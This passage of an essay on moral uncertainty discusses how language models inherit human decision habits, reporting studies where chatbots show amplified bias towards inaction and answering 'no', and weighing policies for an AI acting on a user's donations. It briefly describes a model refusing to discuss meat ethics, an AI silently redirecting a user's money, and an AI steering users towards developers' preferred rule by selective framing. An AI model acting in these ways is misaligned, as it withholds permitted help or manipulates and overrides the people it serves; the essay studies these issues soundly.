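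Splitting the vial between the woman and the chimpanzee was consistent with maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Other compromises are plainly bad. When Jane was torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, splitting her money between fertility treatment and contraception was worse on both views than giving it to malaria nets, so it was a mistake whichever theory of moral uncertainty is true, if any. Picking C is not a mistake of this kind, because neither A nor B is better than C on both views.

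Any assessment of risk aversion has to separate a stable attitude from an effect of wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, some people would have chosen the other programme had they read about deaths instead of lives saved, and no plausible moral view could justify a choice that depends on the wording. The result doesn't show which answer was mistaken. Someone who is equally cautious under both descriptions violates only the requirement of risk neutrality, which Buchak and Allais reject for reasons that many people find persuasive after hearing the opposing arguments.

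The same goes for ambiguity aversion. Wording matters here too: participants in the experiments by Song and colleagues favoured a vague probability only when they read about chances of death. Refusing the unknown urn in the two-draw bet is hard to defend, because that urn can't lower the chance of winning, but a diner who is cautious because she can't put a number on her credence isn't making a comparable mistake.

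Excuses come closest to a clear mistake because they can make a person's preferences circular. For example, a student may give up a Red Cross lottery for $4 although her other choices imply that it is worth $5 to her. Someone could then charge her a few cents for each of a series of swaps that ended with the lottery she started with. People often correct circular choices when they notice them, though nobody seems to have shown Exley's participants theirs. The case is different if the student admits that she simply wants the money. If Kaczmarek and Lloyd are right about optional acts, she may even be entitled to keep it. She would be mistaken if she instead thought that the risk to the charity was her reason.

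Refusing advice isn't worse on every moral view. If Jane gives all $100 to deworming without asking anyone, her gift is worth 500 if view 1 is right, which is more than she could achieve after paying an adviser. Russell has also shown that the usual argument for the value of moral information doesn't hold in general. So whether refusing advice is a mistake has to depend on whether the person would change their mind on reflection. A researcher could show Jane that her offer of a dollar doesn't match how far the advice moved her credence. She might then raise her offer or decide that she had trusted the adviser too much.

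## What AI models do with human moral doubt

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on what people have written, chosen and approved of. The models could therefore pick up people's ways of handling moral doubt, including mistaken ones, and could also develop habits that people don't have. Several experiments have compared models with people on moral dilemmas. Most of these dilemmas leave no doubt about the facts, so the human answers are weak direct evidence about moral uncertainty. The models' answers show how models respond to a moral conflict, but not whether they have anything like a degree of belief in a moral view.

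### How human habits get into a model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Models trained this way tend to reflect a range of human biases, according to *The Bias is in the Details* (2025). The text contains excuses for eating steak as well as arguments against it, so training on it can pass on any departure that is common in writing. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases are harder to correct than social ones because they pervade language, whereas developers can reduce social biases by balancing the data.

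Next, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further to make it a useful assistant. People often rate its answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that raters liked. If raters prefer confident answers, the model will learn to avoid expressing doubt. Ratings could also make the model contradict itself, even if each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater approves when the model tells a user not to leave an important call to help a roommate, and another approves when it tells a user not to stay on the call while a roommate needs help. A model that learns from both will advise against both choices.

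Developers can also fine-tune a model on records of people's choices, which is the most direct way to pass on a departure, or train it on written principles. The principles could pass on their writers' mistakes, or lead to new ones if the model applies a principle too widely. For example, a model trained to respect people's own choices might refuse to discuss whether eating meat is wrong.

### Answering no to both questions

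Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models seemed to exaggerate one human habit and showed another that people hardly had. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, which newer models have since replaced.

In the first study, the models and 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports a similar pattern in the other problems. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the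 time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it only meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

People also tend to prefer inaction in moral dilemmas, which psychologists call omission bias. This isn't always a mistake, since many moral views treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. But that distinction doesn't explain why a model would be so much more willing to help others when helping means changing nothing. Inaction also isn't the same as moral hedging, since the gynaecologist in the first section could do serious wrong by refusing to act.

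The second study, with 474 people, worded the same choice in different ways. Someone who would leave a call to help a roommate should answer yes to "Do you leave?" and no to "Do you stay?" Most of the models leaned towards no on both. GPT-4o was the exception, according to an earlier draft, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. In a third study, based on everyday conflicts from Reddit, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

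Suppose a model answers yes to each question 40 per cent of the time. Its answers then favour leaving 40 per cent of the time on the first question and 60 per cent on the second. The wording accounts for the 20-point gap. The midpoint, 50 per cent, is a better estimate of the model's overall position than either figure alone. By the wording test in the previous section, the gap is a mistake whichever moral view is right.

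The tendency to answer no may have little to do with morality. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. The models instead tended to answer no, even when that meant agreeing.

### Which stage of training was responsible

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had learned only from text. Meta had fine-tuned the second as a chatbot, and researchers had fine-tuned the third, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering no.

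This suggests that something in the chatbot training caused the biases, rather than the text or fine-tuning as such. Centaur is the more informative comparison, because a model that has learned only from text may answer a questionnaire almost at random, and random answers don't lean either way. However, the models compared belong to one family, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the chatbot training caused the problem. The researchers say only that the biases "likely" arise from that training. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that ratings of individual answers are not enough to detect such biases, and that developers should test for inconsistent answers as psychologists do.

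### Newer models and the wording of questions

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) repeated the test on ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million answers. Models were asked whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. A model that answers no to both questions might favor the word "no", or whichever option comes last in the prompt. Huang separated these effects by swapping the order of the options. Replacing yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B then revealed a third effect, a tendency to affirm or reject whatever the question proposes.

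The table gives results for three models answering without written reasoning. Zero means no effect, and 1 and −1 are the largest possible effects. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", the last option, or rejecting.

| Model | Total effect of flipping the question | Due to the word | Due to the order | Tendency to affirm, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
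| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The bias did not simply fade in newer models. Sonnet 4.5 had an even larger bias than the 2024 models, though it was almost entirely a matter of wording and layout. GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed a test that only flipped yes-or-no questions, but it strongly tended to affirm when the labels were neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern.

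Reasoning before answering helped in some cases. It reduced the total effect by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and, at the highest setting tested, lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of order but did not remove the effect of the word.

Wording matters most when a model has no clear preference. Huang had each model rate both courses of action on several scales, and called the difference between the ratings its stance, θ, which runs from −1 to 1. The chance that the model then endorses a course is roughly

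1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where m is how far the wording shifts it and s is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. The sign depends on whether the wording favours the course. For illustration, let m be 0.2 and s be 0.3.

| Stance | Endorses the course if the wording favours it | Endorses the course if the wording is against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 73% |
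| 1 | 98% | 94% |

A chatbot's answer to a hard moral question may therefore depend largely on how the user phrases it. However, a stance near zero may mean that the model consistently rates the options as equally good, rather than that it is in doubt.

When Huang asked for a decision in free text, the models clearly chose one course of action in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 responses. These answers agreed well with the models' ratings, so free text seems a better way to learn a model's position than a yes-or-no question. All of these results apply to particular versions of the models, and Huang warns that a company can change a model without changing its name.

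### Kidneys and coin flips

Models also commit to an answer even when they are explicitly given a way not to. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) took choices between kidney patients from earlier experiments, including those by McElfresh and Boerstler, and gave them to nine models. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, so the results describe models from 2024 and 2025.

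In one set of 14 choices, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people about age and drinking. They disagreed more about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer of them. People picked the less popular patient 17.3 per cent of the time. When researchers asked each model 60 times, it did so between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

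This difference doesn't show that people were less certain, because a group can split 83 to 17 even when every member is sure. But someone who relies on a model's answer won't learn from it that people disagree.

The models were also more rigid than people about trade-offs. In a second experiment, 289 people generally favoured a younger patient over a lighter drinker, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Someone following "my favourite theory" could behave like this if that theory gave one consideration absolute priority, but so could someone with no moral doubts. In cases that divide people, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years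 of life gained and less to time spent waiting.

Dickerson and colleagues then let the models flip a coin. People used this option across most of the cases, while the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, though still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The second would express factual rather than moral doubt. The new wording somewhat changed the responses of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

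The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on 30 choices by each of 132 people, then tested them on 10 further choices by each person. When a coin flip was available, the models correctly predicted 41 to 46 per cent of the choices before training and 56 to 66 per cent afterwards. After training, all four flipped a coin fairly often, which none had done before.

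The models were much worse at predicting when a person would flip a coin. In more than 60 per cent of the cases where a model flipped, the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often people flipped. If people flipped 30 per cent of the time, a model flipping at random would be wrong in 70 per cent of the cases where it flipped.

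The task may be part of the problem. The prompts described the patients but apparently not the person choosing, so a model couldn't tell someone who often flipped from someone who never did. Two simple statistical models trained on the same choices did about as well as the best language model, which also suggests that the data limit accuracy. Boerstler and colleagues found that people answer some of these questions differently from one day to the next.

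People who settle a moral choice by flipping a coin may be unsure which option is right, or they may believe a lottery is fair. A model trained on their choices learns to copy the coin flips but not the reasons for them. Any method that infers values from choices has to deal with this problem.

### Telling a model how to handle doubt

Instead of copying people's indecision, a developer could give a model explicit ways to handle it. *MET*, the July 2026 paper on moral reasoning in six languages, tests a version of this on three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B. The model first picks the ideas most relevant to a case from a list of 37, then reasons with them. Five of the ideas concern moral uncertainty:

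- committing to a single theory
- considering several frameworks
- weighing views by their probability
- optimising
- maximin, or choosing by the worst case

Each test case describes a situation and a character, and the model must classify an act as acceptable, unacceptable or ambiguous from the character's point of view. In one case, the act is punishing a fire chief who let his crew take publicly owned wood. The character cares equally about ethical conduct in public service and about forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer is ambiguous. Before training, Qwen3-4B picked ten ideas, used two of them, and answered that punishing the chief was acceptable.

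Across three sets of moral questions, prompting alone raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 0.8 points out of 100 but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.5 and Gemma3-4B's by 3.5. Further training on examples where the model's reasoning had led to the correct answer raised all three scores above their original levels.

The ideas about moral uncertainty helped in some languages and not in others. In English, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 9.6 points higher with the ideas than without them in cases where it had picked probability weighting, and 4.9 points higher where it had picked maximin. In Korean and Chinese, the ideas as a group lowered scores on average. The researchers suggest this is because Confucian ethics favours a definite moral stance, but a small model may also handle abstract instructions less well in some languages.

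These gains also don't show that probability weighting is the better rule. The model picked several ideas for each case, and the comparison seems to have removed them all at once. It was also asked to report a character's values, not to act on its own doubts. The researchers add that a model can mention more ideas without weighing them against each other, and most rules for moral uncertainty require such weighing.

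### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish principles for their models that describe good judgment more than they set a rule for moral doubt. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train Claude, relies mostly on "holistic judgments" rather than fixed rules. In a summary, Anthropic says it wants Claude to show skill and judgment "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement".

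Anthropic's guidance asks Claude to try to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions rather than adopt a fixed framework, according to a passage quoted in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*. (Metaethical positions are views about what moral claims are, such as moral realism.) This resembles having credences in several moral views, but every rule that uses credences starts there, including "my favourite theory", so the resemblance doesn't show which rule Claude would use. Calibration is also difficult to check. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, but nobody has a list of correct moral answers to compare with Claude's.

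Anthropic cares more about Claude's ethical conduct than about ethical theory. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the company's hope that Claude, like people, can be ethical without first resolving difficult philosophical questions. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic as not wanting to force Claude's ethics to fit "our own flaws and mistakes", which would mean not passing on the mistakes people make when they are morally unsure. But Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text, and warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

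OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, two of which bear on moral doubt. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises these two as being truthful about uncertainty and strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If the diner asks whether to order the steak, a model that follows both would admit any doubt it has and help her reach her own decision. These values are less useful when a model is working on its own, with nobody there to decide.

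Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new spec similar in philosophy to the old one. His main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Cases of moral doubt are often difficult because the considerations conflict.

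## How an AI should correct for human departures

Suppose an AI manages donations for Ruth, who has credence 0.6 in view 1 of the three-option example and 0.4 in view 2. Whenever she chooses for herself, she picks C, the option worth 5 on both views. The AI could respond to this habit in four ways:

- Copy her and pick C.
- Replace her choice with B, which has the highest expected choiceworthiness.
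- Correct her only if she has made a mistake. Choosing C breaks only a disputed rule, so the AI picks C.
- Keep several rules in play, and show her that A is best under "my favourite theory", B under expected choiceworthiness and C under worst-case choice.

The example gives Ruth's credences and values. An AI that had only watched her choose would have to infer them and could get them wrong.

### Copying what people choose

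Copying Ruth's choice leaves her in charge of her own money and doesn't require a theory of moral uncertainty. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule, so a company has little standing to impose one on millions of users. If Ruth has thought about it and still prefers C, an AI that buys her B overrides her for a principle she may reject.

The main objection to copying people's behavior is that it reproduces their excuses and their sensitivity to wording along with the choices they would stand by. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could correctly predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

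Copying Ruth's choice also stops working once the options change. If C isn't on the next list, the AI has to guess why she chose it.

### Reading a credence from a choice

Engineers usually make such guesses with a noisy-rational model. It assumes that people tend to choose better options but make random errors, so that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × expected value).

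If β is 0, people choose at random. As β grows, they choose the best option more and more reliably.

Suppose the AI knows what each option is worth on each view and wants to infer Ruth's credence p in view 1. With β set to 1, the probability that she picks C is

e^5 / (e^(20p − 10) + e^(8 − 4p) + e^5).

The best-fitting credence makes this probability as high as possible. C is worth 5 whatever p is, so the best fit is the credence at which A and B together take the least probability from C. That credence is about 0.68, although Ruth's is 0.6.

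The error matters in later choices. The table shows three new options. The last column allows for caution about moral risk, using Buchak's formula with r(p) = p². Such caution would explain why Ruth prefers C.

| Option | View 1 | View 2 | Expected value at 0.6 | Expected value at 0.68 | Ruth's cautious value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Y | 0 | 13 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
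| Z | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

In a choice between X and Y, Ruth's true credence favours Y, but the credence the AI inferred favours X, because the AI has misread her attitude to risk as a belief about morality. Ruth's caution would also lead her to choose X, so an AI meant to copy her would be right by luck, while one meant to maximise expected choiceworthiness for her would be wrong. In a choice between X and Z, the AI picks X, which is wrong under either aim because Ruth would prefer Z with or without her caution.

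Watching her for longer makes things worse. The model's odds for 0.68 over 0.6 are nearly even after one choice of C, but about 70,000 to one after a hundred.

The estimate also depends on β, falling to 0.62 if β is 0.5 and approaching 0.75 as β grows. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a wrong noise level does little harm if people really choose in this noisy way, but a method that assumes perfect choices can fail if their choices are even slightly imperfect. The model doesn't allow for Ruth's departure, though, because she is consistently cautious rather than noisy.

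Researchers can separate beliefs from values by studying choices in which the values are obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Researchers can assign a win a value of 1 and a loss a value of 0, then use players' serves to infer their beliefs about their chances. Without such restrictions on values, choices reveal at most differences in value between options. In a moral choice, though, the values are part of what the AI is trying to find out.

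Cautious people's choices are especially hard to interpret. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger one and so reveals what she wants. Ruth's choice of C also reveals little about her credence, since she would make it at any credence from 0.5 to about 0.87.

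### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this doesn't separate values from biases. They describe a person by a reward function, which holds what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. These explanations all fit Ruth's choices:

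| What Ruth values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Doing exactly what she does | Picks whatever she values most |
| Nothing | Does what she does regardless of her values |
| Not doing what she does | Picks whatever she values least |
| Two moral views, with credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Cautiously |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce Ruth's behaviour, so it can hardly be much shorter than a program that only describes what she does. The first three explanations add almost nothing to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth needs extra information about her credences and her caution. It is also about as long as its opposite, in which all her values are reversed and she tries to do as badly as possible by them.

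The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is also argued rather than proved. But it is hard to see how simplicity alone could rule out the mirror image.

People often judge one another's motives in similar ways, so they must be relying on something besides behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra beliefs normative assumptions. One is that a choice is probably a mistake if it changes with how the options are worded. An AI can't learn this just by watching people, because someone whose choices change with the wording might value choosing that way.

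### Programs that learn biases

Evans and colleagues had already tried to infer values and biases together by assuming in advance which biases were likely. They used a program to compare many hypothetical people, who differed in what they wanted, what they believed, how randomly they chose and how strongly immediate rewards tempted them, and to find which of them best explained a series of walks through a simple map.

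On three walks, someone went to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. A program that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. The new program, which did, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because passing the donut shop might have tempted the person to go in. Human judges who saw similar routes also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. But a diner who sometimes orders steak and sometimes the vegetarian dish may be tempted, or she may be unsure whether eating meat is wrong. The program could not detect such moral doubt, because it could find only the biases its designers had included.

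Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to learn how simulated people planned, without telling it which biases to look for. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person chooses fairly well or that the researchers know what she wants in some of the tasks. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias increased it.

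More recent work adjusts how much a system learns from each answer. When people train a chatbot by choosing the better of two replies, developers usually apply the noisy-rational model with the same β for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias had influenced a choice, and then set

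β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the threshold at which a choice starts to lose much of its weight and k is how sharply it does so. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a 10 per cent probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90 per cent probability gets 0.02. The system then learns almost nothing from the second choice.

Horter and colleagues tested this on problems about biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, with simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The adjusted models preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. The method depends on people having true preferences behind their biased choices. That is plausible for a question about probability, which has a correct answer. But Ruth's preference for C may be a bias, or it may be what she truly wants. A language model asked to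 decide would also bring its own biases, such as some chatbots' tendency to answer no.

### Replacing people's choices with expected choiceworthiness

An AI that maximised expected choiceworthiness would not have to decide which human habits to keep. With fixed credences and values, it would give the same answer however someone worded the question, and it could reject a common opinion that was wrong. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) defends the approach partly on the grounds that a system that learns only from common opinion will be conservative and unable to correct the people it learns from.

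They built a version from three small language models, one each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The program rescaled each model's scores to have the same spread, then added them with equal weight because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for the three approaches. Its answers partly agreed with ordinary moral judgments. However, common opinion had also influenced how the models represented the theories. The utilitarian model's training data came from crowdworkers who had rated the well-being of only the person described in a sentence, although a utilitarian would count everyone affected.

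The main objection to this policy is that it imposes a disputed rule on people who never accepted it. Ruth could reasonably complain if the AI spent her money on B because of weights taken from a survey of philosophers. The rule's fanaticism makes the problem worse. Szabo and colleagues argue that a society is unlikely to accept machines that may ignore moral views most of its members hold, as the firefighting robot did when it chose which room to enter because of a credence of 0.01.

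The weights may not suit the situation either. In a later example by Szabo and Modgil, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a store of insulin, which many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. In a simple survey question, half of the public might favour judging by consequences. But the robot has little time and can't predict the blockade well, so Szabo and Modgil would reduce the weight of the utilitarian verdict on the insulin. However, adjusting credences separately for each option can lead the robot to choose one option even though every moral view ranks the other higher.

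### When the doubts belong to a whole society

An AI that acts for the public can't use one person's credences. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, proposed using the share of the population that holds each moral view instead. They analysed 1,584 choices by 99 Dutch car commuters, who had accepted or rejected transport policies that changed car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. A latent-class model sorted the commuters into three groups according to their choices.

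The table compares two of the policies. The cheap one lowers the tax by €300 a year and shortens the daily commute by 20 minutes, but causes 100 more serious injuries and five more deaths a year. The safe one has the opposite effects.

| Group | Share of people | Value of the cheap policy | Value of the safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly wants lower tax | 14% | 1.39 | −2.43 |
| Wants everything improved, especially safety | 65% | −0.52 | 3.56 |
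| Mainly wants shorter trips | 22% | 2.88 | −0.40 |
| Weighted total | | 0.48 | 1.88 |

An AI using these totals would choose the safe policy. Martinho and colleagues compared this AI with one that used a single set of average preferences. The two chose different policies in 85 of 5,000 random pairs, or 1.7 per cent.

The weighted total has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, but the shares measure how much people disagree with each other rather than how much they doubt their own views. If everyone is certain but they are split 60 to 40, the AI will act as though it were uncertain. If everyone has credence 0.6 in the same view and follows "my favourite theory", they will all choose alike, and the AI will act as though it were certain. It is also debatable whether a wish for lower car tax is a moral view.

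Adding up the groups' values also assumes that those values are on the same scale. People who choose very consistently get larger estimated values in this kind of model, and so do people who care more. A group could therefore gain influence just by answering carefully.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used a similar method to find four groups with different preferences about the ethics of AI, and estimated how likely each respondent was to belong to each group. These probabilities measure the researchers' uncertainty about which group a respondent belongs to, not her own credences. A respondent with a 60 per cent chance of belonging to one group may have no doubts about her views.

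In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained simulated agents to act on several moral theories without assuming that the theories share a scale. The agents faced versions of the trolley problem, and the designers fixed the credence in each theory in advance. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of its numbers.

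In their first method, Nash voting, each theory had a sub-agent with the same budget of votes, and the program multiplied those votes by the theory's credence. When there was only one decision, each sub-agent cast all its votes for its favourite option, however slight its preference. The theory with the higher credence therefore won whatever the stakes, much as under "my favourite theory". The sub-agents also did not compromise. In one trolley problem, they could let the trolley hit a crowd, push a large man in front of it, or divert it towards two people. They almost never diverted it, although that was the second-best option on both theories. When they had one budget for two dilemmas in a row, the sub-agents sometimes saved votes for the second, which made the first decision somewhat more sensitive to the stakes.

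The second method, variance voting, divides each theory's values by how much they typically vary. It responded to stakes and found the compromise, but adding an option that nobody wanted could change the result. In one test, an agent could divert a trolley from X people towards one person, and in some versions it could also trigger a disaster. On the utilitarian theory, diverting was worth −1, doing nothing −X and the disaster −300. On the deontological theory, the same options were worth −1, 0 and −10.

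Suppose X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, X is 5 this time, and the agent has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism.

| | No disaster option | Disaster option |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian preference for diverting | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Deontological preference for doing nothing | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| The two preferences, weighted by credence | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.02 and 0.09 |
| Choice | Divert | Do nothing |

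The disaster makes the utilitarian values vary far more, so the difference between one death and five hardly counts after rescaling. Nash voting avoids this problem.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that researchers could instead ask experts what to do in morally uncertain cases and infer a common scale from their answers. That would repeat the AI's mistake with Ruth unless the experts maximise expected choiceworthiness. If the experts are cautious, researchers will mistake their caution for a fact about how the theories compare.

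### Correcting only mistakes

The third policy would leave Ruth's choice of C alone but correct choices that depend on wording, that make her worse off on every view she takes seriously, or that she would abandon after reflection. This allows for reasonable disagreement about the rules. Horter and colleagues also cite research in which people sometimes preferred a machine to follow their intention rather than their literal instruction.

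But knowing that someone has made a mistake often doesn't tell the AI what to do instead. A health official might choose cautiously when outcomes are described as lives saved but gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths, and the AI can't tell which choice reflects her values. If it always keeps the cautious answer, it imposes an attitude to risk she may not share. It would do better to show her both descriptions and let her choose again.

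Correcting excuses is more delicate, because the person benefits from them. Exley's students used the risk to a charity as an excuse to keep money for themselves. An AI that silently gave that money to the charity would be enforcing a duty to other people. This is not quite paternalism, because the AI would not be acting for the students' own good, but it still raises the question of who authorised the AI to interfere. If the AI points out the inconsistency and a student replies that she simply wants the money, the AI has no mistake left to correct.

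An AI has more right to make a correction without asking when the person has agreed to that kind of correction in advance and can easily undo it. For example, someone might ask her assistant to test every donation decision under two wordings. A correction is harder to justify if she never learns that it happened.

### What an AI could ask

The AI could have avoided the error in the inference example by asking Ruth for her credence. If she says 0.6 and the AI knows what the options are worth to her, it can learn something about her caution from her choice, instead of her credence. In Buchak's formula, her choice would mean that r(0.4) is below 0.25.

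The AI could check this by offering her a choice with the same values but no moral doubt. She could take 5 units of something she is sure is good, or a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of 8 units and a 60 per cent chance of 4. If she takes the sure 5 again, she is probably cautious in general. If she takes the gamble, her preference for C must come from something else, such as a dislike of moral risk in particular or a belief that treating both views evenly is right. Gambles for money would be a poor substitute, because people's attitudes to financial and moral risk were almost unrelated in Jabarian's survey.

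Repeating a question helps to separate noise from a settled attitude. In the noisy-rational model, the probability that Ruth chooses C never exceeds 39 per cent, whatever her credence and however large β is. The probability that she picks C ten times out of ten is therefore at most about one in 12,500. If she does, the AI should conclude that the model is wrong and stop adjusting the credence it attributes to her. If her answers vary, noise or a shifting credence becomes more plausible.

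An AI cannot detect some biases by watching a person's choices, however long it watches. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a person who learns by experience which options work, while an observer sees only her choices. Suppose an option succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and she notices every success but mistakes a quarter of the failures for successes. To her, the option seems to succeed 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 70 per cent of the time. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option really does succeed 70 per cent of the time, so the observer cannot tell the two apart.

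An observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. A person with this bias discounts failures more the surer she is that an option works. If the observer makes the option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will abandon it, but a biased person who is confident enough will keep choosing it. The test doesn't detect every bias, because someone who overlooks some successes but sees failures correctly will react to the failures as an unbiased person does.

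These results concern beliefs about facts, and sabotaging someone's choices to diagnose her would be hard to defend outside an experiment. When the doubt is moral, the AI could give Ruth a good argument for view 2 and ask for her credence again. If arguments for view 1 always move her and equally good arguments for view 2 never do, she may be dismissing evidence she doesn't like. But the AI would have to judge whether the arguments are equally good, which is partly a moral question.

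An AI that learns from many users also has to consider who answers which questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a trait such as expertise can influence both which replies people see and which they prefer. Users who ask about shrimp welfare probably care more about shrimp than other people do. If an AI learned what people think about shrimp only from those conversations, it would overestimate how much everyone else cares. Asking a random sample of users the same questions would reduce this problem.

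Finally, the AI can show people how their choices conflict. It could remind Ruth that a die roll between A and B would match C on either view. It should also give her the best reason to keep C, which is that the die might land on A and view 2 might be right. In experiments with lotteries, people were more willing to give up their choices when they saw only an abstract rule than when they also saw a reason to break it. By showing only the rule, an AI could therefore lead many users to the one its developers prefer without telling them anything false.

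### Showing people where the rules disagree

Under the fourth policy, the AI works out what several rules recommend and leaves the choice to the person, so it doesn't need to know which rule is right. *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), from Harvard's Center for Ethics, describes how Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu compared GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude models' answers to ethical dilemmas with people's answers. According to a summary by Harvard's Ash Center, they similarly recommend that models alert users to competing values instead of giving confident recommendations.

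Showing Ruth the disagreement would also let her correct some of the AI's errors. If the AI told her that it preferred X to Z because she seemed 68 per cent sure of view 1, she could reply that she was only 60 per cent sure and didn't like gambling on it.

The main objection is that people use an AI partly to avoid such decisions. Ruth won't want bargaining theory explained every time she donates. Some people might also use the disagreement as an excuse to do what they already want, as the diner might to order the steak.

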